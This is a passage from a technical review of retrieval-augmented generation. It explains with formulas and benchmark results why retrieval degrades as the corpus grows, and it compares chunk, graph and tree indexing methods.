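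Other evidence suggests that missing passages remain the main problem even with a much larger reader model. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) used GLM-5.1 to answer 2,099 questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers. These corpora are full of distractors because each writer returns to the same themes in a similar style. For 86% of the wrong answers from basic RAG, the reader model had received less than half of the necessary evidence.

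The choice of reader affected which method scored higher. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the same retrieved evidence for a sample of the questions. With that reader, the memory system EverMemOS scored 72.1 on questions that needed two documents, significantly above the 62.6 of HippoRAG2, a graph-based method. With GLM-5.1 on the full set, HippoRAG2 had scored slightly higher, 58.9 to 56.0. The ranking of methods in ASTRA-QA may be equally sensitive to the reader, even if the overall decline is not.

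Banerjee and colleagues come closest to testing a wider corpus with strong readers. They used 50 questions about news, each requiring two to four facts from different articles. In one condition, the system searched all 609 articles and passed ten chunks to the reader. These chunks contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. In the other condition, the reader received the full text of every source article for the question, plus 20 unrelated articles.

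GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly after the search and 86% with the full articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and 82% correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash 44% and 78%. Using a better model evidently did not make up for evidence that the search had missed. But the two conditions differ in whether they include a search as well as in the number of articles, and Banerjee and colleagues caution against treating them as a matched comparison. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the wider corpus would require a search limited to the source articles and the 20 others.

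## Why relevant passages fall in the ranking as the corpus grows

A relevant passage can drop out of the top ten even if its score stays the same, because each text added to the corpus might score higher. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) expresses this as a formula and tests it with up to 100 million texts.

### The chance of being outranked

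Suppose a question has one relevant passage in a corpus of n passages, and each of the other n − 1 has the same small probability p of scoring higher. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Therefore

chance that at least one scores higher = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

average number that score higher = p(n − 1)

The table uses p = 0.00001, which means one irrelevant passage in 100,000 scores higher than the relevant one. The relevant passage drops out of the top ten when at least ten others outrank it.

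| Passages in the corpus (n) | Average number ranked higher | Chance of losing first place | Chance of leaving the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 500,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 54% |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

The retriever's accuracy, as measured by p, is the same in every row. It ranks the relevant passage first for almost every question when the corpus has 1,000 passages, but for hardly any when it has a million. Giving the reader the top ten passages helps up to a point. The reader still receives the relevant passage 97% of the time at 500,000 passages, but almost never at two million.

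The decline is more gradual in real corpora because p differs between questions. For example, p might be one in a billion for a question that repeats a rare term from the relevant passage and one in a hundred for a vaguely worded question.

The first formula also assumes that passages outrank the relevant one independently of each other. The average number that rank higher does not depend on this assumption, but the chance of the relevant passage leaving the top ten does. Suppose the 100,000 passages in the second row are really 10,000 texts with ten copies of each. On average, one passage still ranks higher, but copies of the same text rank together, so a single text can push the relevant passage out of the top ten. The chance of this is 9.5%, compared with one in nine million if the passages were independent. *AdaWidth* (2026) lists correlated documents, dense clusters and duplicated content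 as reasons why the simple calculation fails. A company archive with ten drafts of every report is closer to the example with copies than to a collection of independent passages.

### What determines p

Reimers and Gurevych derive p from geometry. If all embeddings have length 1, the question and the passages are points on a sphere. The relevant passage lies at some angle θ from the question, and any passage at a smaller angle scores higher. Those positions form a cap on the sphere with the question at its centre. If irrelevant passages lie evenly over the sphere, p is the cap's share of the surface:

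p = ½ I((d − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²θ

Here d is the number of dimensions and I is the regularised incomplete beta function. For an angle of 60 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.5), the cap covers 25% of a three-dimensional sphere. In ten dimensions it covers about 6%, and in 100 dimensions roughly one part in 20 million.

By this calculation, a few hundred dimensions would be enough for almost any corpus. In practice, embeddings crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading evenly over the sphere, so irrelevant passages are much closer to the question than the formula assumes. Reimers and Gurevych measured far more errors than the formula predicts. Extra dimensions helped only a little in their main test. At the largest corpus size, going from 128 to 768 dimensions raised their best model's score from 27.3 to 28.6 out of 100.

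### Tests with growing corpora

The main test used MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search questions and web passages. Reimers and Gurevych started with the 7,433 relevant passages for 6,980 questions and added random passages until the index held all 8.8 million. They scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the relevant passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on, with 0 for anything below tenth place. The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100.

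| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Dense, without hard negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Dense, with hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

Negatives are the irrelevant passages that a dense retriever learns to score low in training. Hard negatives resemble the question, and in this case they were passages that a lexical search had ranked high. When trained without hard negatives, the dense model was nine points ahead of BM25 on the small index but slightly behind on the full one. Reimers and Gurevych conclude that a retriever's advantage on a small index is weak evidence that it will be better on a large one.

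Some of this decline may come from incomplete labelling. MS MARCO usually has one labelled passage per question, though others may answer it equally well. An index with more web passages is likely to contain more of these unlabelled answers, and each one that ranks above the labelled passage counts as a mistake.

To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych ran a second test in which they added random strings of letters and spaces, which cannot answer anything. BM25 never ranked a string above the relevant passage, even with 100 million of them in the index. The best dense model ranked one above it for 2.1% of questions with 100,000 strings, and for 7.0% with 100 million. The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, which reads a title along with each passage, did so for 12.1% of questions when the strings carried real Wikipedia titles.

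The second test shows that dense retrievers make genuine errors more often as an index grows, but it does not show how much of the 63-point fall in the first test comes from such errors and how much from unlabelled answers. The 7% figure is presumably an underestimate, because real web passages resemble the questions far more than gibberish does.

The independence assumption also fails badly for the random strings. Given that 100,000 strings cause an error on 2.1% of questions, the formula with a single p predicts that 100 million would cause one on practically every question, but they do so on only 7%. In a plot by Reimers and Gurevych, the strings bunch together in one region that overlaps with only some of the questions, which suggests that most additional strings land near questions that were already affected.

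In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) repeated the first kind of test with a small off-the-shelf embedding model on a laptop. They used 200 MS MARCO questions and kept the relevant passages in the index at every size. As the index grew from 1,000 to 1 million passages, nDCG@10 (the measure of ranking quality that *FormBench* also uses) fell from 0.990 to 0.736 for the dense retriever and from 0.835 to 0.409 for BM25. At 1 million passages, the dense retriever's top ten still contained 86.8% of the relevant passages. Much of the fall in nDCG came from passages that dropped from first place to third or seventh, which matters less to a language model that receives all ten results than to a person who reads only the first.

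Those figures come from an exact search, which compares the question with every passage. Large systems often save time with an approximate search, which skips most of the index and sometimes misses a passage that should have ranked high. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the share of relevant passages that each kind of search found. Two approximate methods fell 1.5 and 3.4 percentage points below the exact search at 500,000 passages, and 3.5 and 7.8 points below it at 1 million. In a large corpus, approximate search can therefore cause relevant passages to be missed, in addition to those lost through crowding.

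Web passages are short and varied, unlike the long manuals and reports in many organisations' archives. Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested retrieval on such an archive, at the Wyoming Department of Transportation, in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*. They took 32 questions whose answers were in 16 documents, and added other documents at random until the index held all 1,128.

| Documents in the index | Share of the top ten from the question's own sources | Recall of those sources |
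|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 100% |
| 100 | 67% | 94% |
| 400 | 47% | 91% |
| 1,128 | 28% | 75% |

With the full index, a factual question would still have a reasonable chance of success, but an abstract one would have about three passages from the right documents, down from eight. Subedi and colleagues counted only the labelled sources as relevant, so some of the passages from other documents may have been useful. The sample is also small.

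The categories in the archive differ greatly in size. Crash reports make up 2% of the department's documents but 35% of its chunks, because they are long. The design manuals supply fewer than 2% of the chunks, and 53% of the top results for questions about them came from other categories. For the construction manuals, which have almost five times as many chunks, only 10% did. Small categories also tended to do worse in the archives of six other state transport departments, though there were exceptions, such as Wyoming's annual reports, where only 12% of the results came from other categories.

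### Limits of a single vector

The calculation so far concerns one relevant passage at a time, but answering an abstract question requires a set of them. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) work out how many dimensions a retriever needs to be able to return any set of k documents from a corpus of n.

For each set, there must be a question vector that scores every document in the set above every document outside it. Weller and colleagues require a gap of at least 2γ between the two groups. It follows that the question vectors for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and a sphere has room for only so many points at that distance from each other. The number of possible sets, C(n, k), cannot exceed that number of points. This gives a minimum for the number of dimensions d:

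d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 23 dimensions to return every possible set of ten documents from a corpus of 1,000, and at least 52 for a corpus of 1 million. Returning every possible set of 1,000 documents from 1 million takes at least 3,296 dimensions. The limit is much tighter if the sets can be of any size. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a proof that an embedding with d dimensions cannot separate every possible set once the corpus has more than d + 1 documents, which is 769 documents for 768 dimensions.

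A minimum of 52 dimensions is no obstacle for a system that retrieves ten passages, but Weller and colleagues stress that the true requirement is higher. When they adjusted vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without any text, they needed more than 18 dimensions for pairs out of 100 documents, where the formula gives four. Extrapolating from such small experiments, they estimate that 768 dimensions could handle every pair in a corpus of up to 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions up to 250 million. But users ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so this limit is unlikely to explain why ordinary retrieval gets worse as the corpus grows from a few dozen chunks to a few thousand.

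Their benchmark, LIMIT, has 50,000 short profiles, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct profiles. The questions cover nearly every pairing of the same 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100, while BM25 was close to perfect. The models also failed on a version with only those 46 profiles, even though 12 dimensions are enough to solve it and the models had many more. A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot fully explain their failures.

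BM25 did well because the questions and profiles share wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's fell by 39%.

In *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in training. A dense retriever learns to pick the relevant passage from K candidates, but then has to pick it from a corpus of N passages. They prove that the log-probabilities from training are too high by at least log(N/K) minus a term that depends on how the developer chose the candidates. With 100 candidates and the natural logarithm, log(N/K) is 4.6 for a corpus of 10,000 passages and 9.2 for a corpus of 1 million.

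This cannot fully explain falling ranks, because the correction is the same for every passage on a given question and so leaves their order unchanged. The evidence on ranking is experimental. Retrieval kept improving as Zhang and colleagues added negatives, with no sign of levelling off. Hard negatives were less dependable than in the tests by Reimers and Gurevych. When half of the negatives were hard, the share of questions with the right passage ranked first fell from 52.4% to 39.5%. Training on hard negatives can therefore help or hurt.

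### Related documents have a larger p

A passage on crop irrigation is very unlikely to outrank a good passage on program repair, whereas one on bug detection might well do so. If a corpus contains both kinds, the average number of passages that rank higher is a sum:

average = (p for related passages × their number) + (p for unrelated passages × their number)

If p is 0.01 for related passages and 0.00001 for unrelated ones, adding 500 related passages pushes the relevant passage down five places on average, and adding 100,000 unrelated ones pushes it down one place. ASTRA-QA's clustered scope, which adds the most similar documents first, fits this pattern.

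Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation*, compared the two kinds of widening directly. Each of their 300 test questions describes one biomedical paper. The retriever has to find it among 30 papers that mostly share keywords, among 30 random papers, or among all 8,211. The table shows how often the retriever ranked the right paper first.

| Embedding model | 30 related papers | 30 random papers | All 8,211 papers |
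|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 67.3% | 73.7% | 24.0% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 40.7% | 48.3% | 8.0% |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 30.0% | 27.3% | 3.0% |

For the best model, the difference between related and random papers is modest, equivalent to a p about 30% higher for related ones. Three of the nine models that Lee and colleagues tested did slightly better with related papers than with random ones. All three were among the weakest, and a model that often misses the right paper even among random ones may not be sensitive enough to show a difference.

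The study's design probably makes the gap between the related and random groups look smaller than it is. Lee and colleagues chose each question to distinguish its paper from the related papers in its group, which made the related condition easier. They did nothing similar for the random groups, where they found that many of the choices counted as wrong were valid alternative answers. The same problem must affect the search over all 8,211 papers, so some of the fall to 24% probably comes from counting valid answers as wrong.

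The difference is much larger between corpora that vary more in how similar their passages are to each other. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) wrote questions for four similarly sized corpora (3,200 to 4,100 chunks), so size cannot explain the results. They measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between passages, and redundancy as the share of facts that also appear in another passage. The last column is the share of questions for which Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked all the necessary evidence in the top ten.

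| Corpus | Similarity | Redundancy | All evidence in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.8% | 1.4% | 88.7% |
| Patents | 29.0% | 49.7% | 63.1% |
| Company financial reports | 35.1% | 63.2% | 47.4% |
| US federal law | 40.7% | 25.1% | 41.5% |

The results worsen steadily as similarity rises, but not as redundancy rises. The legal corpus has the worst result although it repeats fewer facts than the patents or the financial reports. Cho and Lee accept any passage that contains the required fact, so repetition gives the retriever several correct passages to find. Four corpora are too few to settle this, especially as the questions also differ between them. The penalty also depends on how much evidence a question needs. In the financial reports, the search succeeded for 90.1% of questions that needed one fact and for 8.5% of those that needed four. On Wikipedia, it succeeded for 66.4%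 of four-fact questions.

In a specialised corpus, even random additions are related documents. The random passages added to the index in *FormBench* all come from formulation patents, which may be why the models with extra training on such patents lost the least performance as the index grew. According to *FormBench*, matching the general subject is enough in a small index, but a large one contains many near misses that only a specially trained model can tell apart from the relevant passages.

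Similar wording also removes the advantage BM25 had with random strings. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) tests retrieval as the corpus grows from 64,000 to 326 million tokens and the amount of confusingly similar material increases. BM25 deteriorated rapidly, and the best dense model's success rate in the top ten fell from 93% to 68%.

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023), an early practical case, contains questions about company filings, such as what Boeing's cost of goods sold was in the 2022 financial year. Boeing's reports for other years contain almost the same sentences and tables, and the passage with the right figure may not repeat the company's name. Islam and colleagues set up a separate index for each filing and a shared index for all 360. They expected the separate indexes to work better because each covers far less text. With the shared index, GPT-4-Turbo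 answered wrongly or refused to answer 81% of 150 questions.

Crowding was one of several causes of that result. *Greenback Bears and Fiscal Hawks* (2024) reports 55% correct answers with a shared index of about the same size. Embeddings adapted to finance accounted for eight points of the improvement. The rest came from other changes, including rewriting the question before the search and using GPT-4o to write the answer.

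### Changing what the retriever compares

If p depends on how closely irrelevant text resembles the question, a system can try to lower p by indexing something other than raw chunks. The embedding of a chunk that covers several topics blends them, so it may be moderately close to many questions and very close to none. In *M-RAG* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each document into short records before any question arrives. Each record has a key of about 20 tokens, which describes what a user might want to know, and a value of about 50 to 65 tokens, which contains the evidence. The retriever compares the question only with the keys, and the reader receives only the values.

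The method was tested on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories. The corpus grew from the one correct document to the full collection, while the question, the reader model and the amount of retrieved text stayed the same. Unlike most of the tests above, this one scored the final answer, by its word overlap with a reference answer (F1).

| Method | F1 with the correct document only | F1 with the full corpus | Share kept |
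|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chunks of 128 tokens | 0.131 | 0.072 | 54.7% |
| M-RAG | 0.151 | 0.134 | 88.8% |

When the search widened, retrieval with fixed chunks lost almost half of its score and M-RAG lost about a ninth, so how much the score drops when the same documents are added depends heavily on the index. However, both methods started from a very low score, and Sun and colleagues report this test for only one dataset. The added documents were also a random selection from the same collection, and most stories have little in common. A corpus of sequels, or of several retellings of one story, would be a harder test for the keys.

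## Why a fixed number of passages covers less of a scattered answer

An abstract answer may need a dozen passages, but the retriever still returns only k. Even a perfect search may miss some of them, and each retrieved passage from an unhelpful document can displace one that contains part of the answer.

### Ten places for a whole paper

The basic system that Wang and colleagues tested passes ten chunks to the language model, and the average paper in the summary questions has about 45. Even if all ten come from the right paper, they cover at most 22% of it. For that paper to fill half of the ten places, each of its chunks must be about 13 times as likely to be retrieved as each of the 585 other chunks in the average cluster, or about 420 times as likely as each of the 18,860 others in the pool.

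Seeing 22% of the text does not limit the answer to 22% of the topics, because papers repeat their main terms. Suppose that each of 17 reference topics appears in three of the 45 chunks, and that the retriever picks chunks from the paper without regard to topic. If the paper gets j of the ten places, the chance that a given topic reaches the reader is

1 − C(42, j) / C(45, j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The table applies this formula and assumes that the reader uses every topic it receives. For precision, it also assumes that the answer contains one unmatched topic for every two correct ones, plus one wrong topic for every two chunks from other papers.

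| Places held by the right paper | Topics covered, out of 17 | Topic recall | Topic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 54% | 67% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 19% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 7% | 18% |

When passages from other papers take five of the ten places, recall loses 44% of its value and precision loses 24%. Precision falls less because the answer gets shorter when there is less evidence. If the reader ignored the other papers completely, precision would stay at 67% in every row.

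The published scores mostly fit this pattern. In eight of the eleven configurations, recall fell by a larger proportion than precision between the narrow and pooled scopes. For example, HiRAG's recall fell from 67.5% to 27.8%, while its precision fell from 77.3% to 67.0%.

The answers to some abstract questions are less scattered. One or two chunks of a survey may contain most of the reference topics for a comparison, which would help explain why basic RAG does much better on two-way comparisons than on summaries.

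### How much of the needed information reaches the reader

Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, measure what the retrieved passages contain separately from what the answer contains. Their framework, CRUX, starts from news summaries that people wrote from known sets of articles. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) turns each summary into an open-ended request and a list of detailed sub-questions. It then grades, from 0 to 5, how well each passage answers each sub-question. A grade of 3 or more counts as an answer, and

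coverage = sub-questions answered by at least one passage / all answerable sub-questions

The same formula applies to the finished answer. There are 150 requests, drawn from the summary collections DUC and Multi-News, and the search corpus has about 500,000 passages. For each request, Ju and colleagues select a small set of source passages that together answer every sub-question. They let each retriever return exactly as many passages as this set contains. That number is always enough to cover every sub-question, so any gap in what the retrieved passages cover comes from the ranking.

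| Passages given to the reader | DUC: passages | DUC: answer | Multi-News: passages | Multi-News: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% | – | 21.4% |
| BM25 | 44.4% | 35.8% | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Search with the highest passage coverage | 56.6% | 44.4% | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| Ideal set | 100% | 64.6% | 100% | 61.8% |

Even the best combinations of retriever and reranker covered little more than half of the sub-questions. When given the ideal set of passages, the reader, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, still lost more than a third of the information. Better retrieval alone would therefore leave a sizeable gap in coverage with this reader, though a stronger reader might use more of the passages.

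Coverage is poor partly because a retriever usually scores each passage on its own, so five passages that make the same point can all rank high and take five places. *LANCER* (2026) notes that most retrievers favour documents containing common facts, which leaves less room for rarer ones.

Selecting passages for variety alone can reduce coverage. When Ju and colleagues used a standard method that penalises passages for resembling those already chosen, the dense retriever's coverage on DUC fell from 52.1% to 42.7%. Such a method can favour off-topic passages, because they also differ from those already chosen.

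Choosing passages for the parts of the question they address seems to work better. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) tests such a method on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from Google searches. With three passages, the method produced exactly the right answer 51.3% of the time, compared with 46.8% for ten passages chosen by cosine similarity. The choice of passages can evidently matter more than their number, though an abstract answer has many more parts to cover.

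In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coverage of search results predicts the coverage of the final answer. They ran five retrievers, each either alone or with one of two rerankers, for 15 search setups. They gave the results to several answer-writing systems, all with Llama 70B as the reader. The tasks included 19 detailed report requests over more than 10 million news articles and 55 short questions over web passages.

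The table shows how closely the scores for the top 20 search results tracked answer coverage across individual requests. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other. The iterative system reads its first results, looks for gaps and searches again.

| Score for the search results | Reports, single search | Reports, iterative search | Short questions, single search |
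|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, with a penalty for repetition | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Share of the required facts found | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Relevance of the documents | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.35 |

Finding more relevant documents barely predicted whether a report would be complete, but for short questions relevance predicted completeness nearly as well as coverage did, probably because a single very relevant document can often answer them.

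The difference largely disappears when scores are averaged over all requests. For reports with a single search, average relevance correlated with answer coverage at 0.85, and the first coverage score at 0.81. Retrievers that score well on relevance also tend to score well on coverage. A developer could therefore use either score to choose a retriever, but would need a coverage score to find out why a particular report is incomplete.

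As in CRUX, much of the improvement in retrieval did not carry over to the answer. BM25 alone found 54.5% of the required facts in its top 20, and the single-search reports covered 44.9%. The search with the best coverage found 87.4%, but the reports covered only 56.8%. The two measures differ somewhat, because the system could use up to 50 documents and a fact counted as covered only if the report cited a document that contained it.

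Repeated searching made the choice of retriever less important but did not improve the reports overall. The iterative system's coverage stayed between 49% and 57% across all 15 searches, while the single-search system's ranged from 45% to 61%.

### Answers spread over a whole collection

Some questions need evidence from dozens or hundreds of documents. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces GlobalQA, a benchmark of such questions built from more than 2,000 résumés. Its roughly 13,000 questions require counting, sorting or finding the highest or lowest values, as in "Which domain has the highest average years of experience?" About 43% need more than 20 documents, and none needs more than 50.

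Standard RAG, which retrieved 20 documents per question, had an average answer F1 of about 1.5%. The score was practically the same with reader models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. If a question needs 50 documents, retrieving 20 limits recall to 40%, but the actual results were far below that limit, with an F1 of 8.1% for finding the right documents. For a question that needs exactly 20 documents, this would mean that fewer than two of the 20 retrieved were correct.

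The limit on the number of passages is therefore only part of the problem in GlobalQA. A question about average experience does not closely resemble any one résumé, so similarity is a poor way to choose among them. Luo and colleagues' system filters the documents with a language model and uses separate tools for counting and sorting. It reached 6.6%, which is better but still very low.

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to collections of up to 10 million tokens. The documents are long reports and similar texts on finance, education and property. A typical question is how many companies generated more cash from financing than from their operations. Lu and colleagues obtain the correct answers by extracting the figures into a table and running database queries on it. The systems under test receive only the original documents.

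The table shows the accuracy of three methods, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 329 questions at each size. The memory agent reads the whole collection piece by piece, updating fixed-length notes as it goes.

| Size of the collection | Standard RAG | Memory agent | Whole collection in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 55.9% | 67.6% | 80.2% |
| 1 million | 17.4% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| 4 million | 2.4% | 22.1% | too long |
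| 10 million | 1.2% | 11.1% | too long |

In three of the four document groups at 4 million tokens, and in all four at 10 million, standard RAG retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents. It could not have retrieved a figure from every document in those groups, however good the ranking was.

These results do not measure distraction, because a larger collection in CorpusQA also contains more of the evidence that the answer requires. In ASTRA-QA, by contrast, the evidence for a question stays the same as other documents are added. Reading and calculation also get harder as the CorpusQA collection grows: accuracy fell by almost 30 points between the two smaller sizes even when the model received the whole collection.

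Missing one item also matters more in a count than in a summary. A summary that omits one of 17 topics still has a recall of 94%, but a count that omits one company is wrong. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the difficulties for standard RAG. One possible remedy is to extract the figures into a table beforehand.

### Passing on more text

If ten places are too few, a designer can raise k. The k needed depends on the corpus:

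k = supporting passages wanted + distractors that outrank the weakest of them

*SAGE* (2026) uses this sum to derive a limit on how large k has to be. Suppose a summary needs eight chunks from one paper, and nothing else in that paper outranks them. In the narrow scope, a k of 8 is enough. If 1% of the other chunks in the average cluster outrank the weakest of the eight, they add six distractors, and k has to be 14. If 0.1% of the chunks that the pool adds also outrank it, they add another 18, and k has to be 32. The reader then receives all eight supporting chunks, but three quarters of the prompt is distractors.

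Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, measured this tradeoff by giving summarising models retrieved articles instead of the correct ones. For most datasets, they used the reference summary itself as the search query, which makes retrieval easier than it would be in practice. The table shows results on Multi-News for PRIMERA, a model designed to summarise several documents together. They set k to either the average number of source articles per summary or the largest number for any summary. With the correct articles, PRIMERA scored 31.7 on ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with the reference.

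| Setting of k | Source articles found | Share of retrieved articles that were sources | Loss in ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 74% | 64% | 2.8 points |
| Maximum | 82% | 22% | 7.4 points |

The larger k found more of the source articles, but the loss in quality more than doubled. Distraction may not be the only cause, because the models had a fixed input length. Giorgi and colleagues divided that length among the articles, so a larger k left less room for each one. Retrieving more documents without increasing the total amount of text can reduce coverage even when it improves document recall.

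Later studies show that additional passages bring diminishing returns. In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents, raising k from 5 to 20 increased the share of evidence found from 73.6% to 88.2%. Raising it from 20 to 30 added only 2.7 points but increased the amount of text by 44%.

Whether the answers improve depends on the task and the system. When Wu and colleagues raised k from 5 to 15 for questions about Chinese prose writers, the share of supporting passages fell, but the answers kept getting better. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) reports less success with questions that require complete sets of items. LightRAG's recall rose from 0.03 to over 0.15, but its accuracy fluctuated without a clear gain. This is plausible for a counting task, because a system that retrieves 15% of the items is hardly more likely to give the right total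 than one that retrieves 3%.

In GlobalQA, a method that alternates between searching and reasoning did best with 10 documents and worse with 30 than with 5. Luo and colleagues' system, which filters out irrelevant documents before answering, was still improving at 30. The best number of documents for one system may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same corpus and questions.

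Choosing k is unnecessary if the whole collection fits in a long-context model's prompt. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, compared this approach with retrieval. They generated ten collections of about 100 short documents and planted each finding in at least five documents. The models had to summarise the findings on one subtopic and cite every document that contained them. They received either the entire collection, about 93,000 tokens on average, or the 15,000 tokens that a retriever ranked highest.

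| GPT-4o received | Coverage of findings | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 tokens chosen at random | 54.0% | 21.9% |
| 15,000 tokens chosen by a reranker | 70.4% | 41.3% |
| 15,000 tokens chosen with knowledge of the findings | 76.6% | 54.6% |
| The whole collection | 66.1% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o had slightly lower coverage and much worse citations when given the whole collection, which was about six times as much text as the reranker selected. Claude 3 Opus had almost the same coverage (76.5% with the reranker and 76.2% with the whole collection), and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better with the whole collection.

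Retrieval probably did so well on coverage because findings were repeated across documents. If a finding appears in five of 100 documents, a random selection of 15 has a 56% chance of including at least one of them. If it appears in only one, the chance falls to 15%. CorpusQA is closer to the single-document case, since each company's figures generally come from its own report. There, using the whole collection gave far better results than retrieval at both collection sizes that fitted in the prompt.

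Many summaries in ASTRA-QA would not need such a long prompt. The average paper has 22,900 tokens, so a system that included the whole paper in the prompt instead of ten chunks would remove the 22% limit. It would still have to find the right paper among the 422 in the pool.

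## How graph and tree indexes respond to a wider corpus

With dense retrieval, adding documents to the corpus leaves the existing chunks and their embeddings unchanged. Most of the tree and graph methods that Wang and colleagues tested have a language model write new text for the index, such as summaries of several chunks. One retrieved summary can cover the content of many chunks, which should help when an answer is scattered across a paper. But a summary's content depends on which documents were in the corpus when the model wrote it, so widening the corpus can change existing entries as well as add competing ones.

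### What each method builds and searches

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of summaries. It splits the text into chunks of about 100 tokens, groups chunks with similar embeddings, and uses a language model to summarise each group. It then embeds, groups and summarises the summaries in the same way until no useful groups remain. A chunk can belong to several groups. The search usually ignores the layers of the tree, ranks all chunks and summaries together by similarity to the question, and returns the top results up to 2,000 tokens (about 20 items).

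RAPTOR groups chunks by similarity, regardless of which document they come from. If the corpus is a single paper, every summary is about that paper, but if it holds a dozen papers on program repair, one summary of the copy mechanism may combine chunks from four of them without recording which point came from which paper. That could help with a comparison, but it's a problem for a summary of one paper. The original chunks stay in the index, so a mixed summary only does harm if it ranks high enough to reach the reader. Sarthi and colleagues found minor hallucinations in about 4% of the summaries, but a mixed summary can mislead even if all its details are accurate.

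GraphRAG, by Edge and colleagues, builds a graph of entities, such as people, organisations or techniques. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. GraphRAG merges entities with exactly the same name and condenses their descriptions into one. An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, or groups of closely connected entities, and the model writes a report on each community.

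GraphRAG can search this graph in two ways. In the version that Zhou and colleagues implemented, local search finds the entities most similar to the question, then adds their direct relationships, the chunks where connected entities appear together, and reports on the communities they belong to. In global search, the model reads every community report at a chosen level, in shuffled batches. It writes a partial answer from each batch and rates that answer's helpfulness from 0 to 100. GraphRAG drops the answers rated 0 and combines the highest-rated of the others.

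Merging entities by name can join unrelated things. An electrical transformer and the transformer used in language models would become one entity with one description. Edge and colleagues say that GraphRAG handles the opposite error well, where one thing has two names, because both names usually end up in the same community. Community reports can also span several papers. Global search relies only on the model's ratings of its partial answers to guard against unhelpful reports.

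LightRAG's graph is similar but attaches keywords to the relationships. For each question, a language model picks out specific and general keywords. The low mode matches the specific keywords to entities, then collects the relationships and chunks linked to them. The high mode matches the general keywords to relationships, then collects the entities and chunks linked to those. The hybrid mode does both. An entity such as "attention mechanism" may have relationships from dozens of papers, and the low mode selects from all of them. A relationship is usually more specific because it includes two entities and describes how they are connected.

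Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, use a graph only to choose passages, so the reader still receives original text. A language model turns each passage into triples of two phrases and the relation between them. HippoRAG also links any two phrases whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. When a question arrives, the model extracts its named entities and HippoRAG finds the closest phrases in the graph. It then calculates where a random walk from those phrases would spend its time, if at each step the walk had a 50% chance of returning to the start. The score of a passage is

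score = sum over all phrases of (share of time at the phrase × number of times it occurs in the passage)

One example question is which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. HippoRAG can find the professor even if no single passage mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's, because walks through its graph from the two phrases meet at a professor connected to both. It ranked Thomas Südhof first, while an ordinary retriever's top three did not include him.

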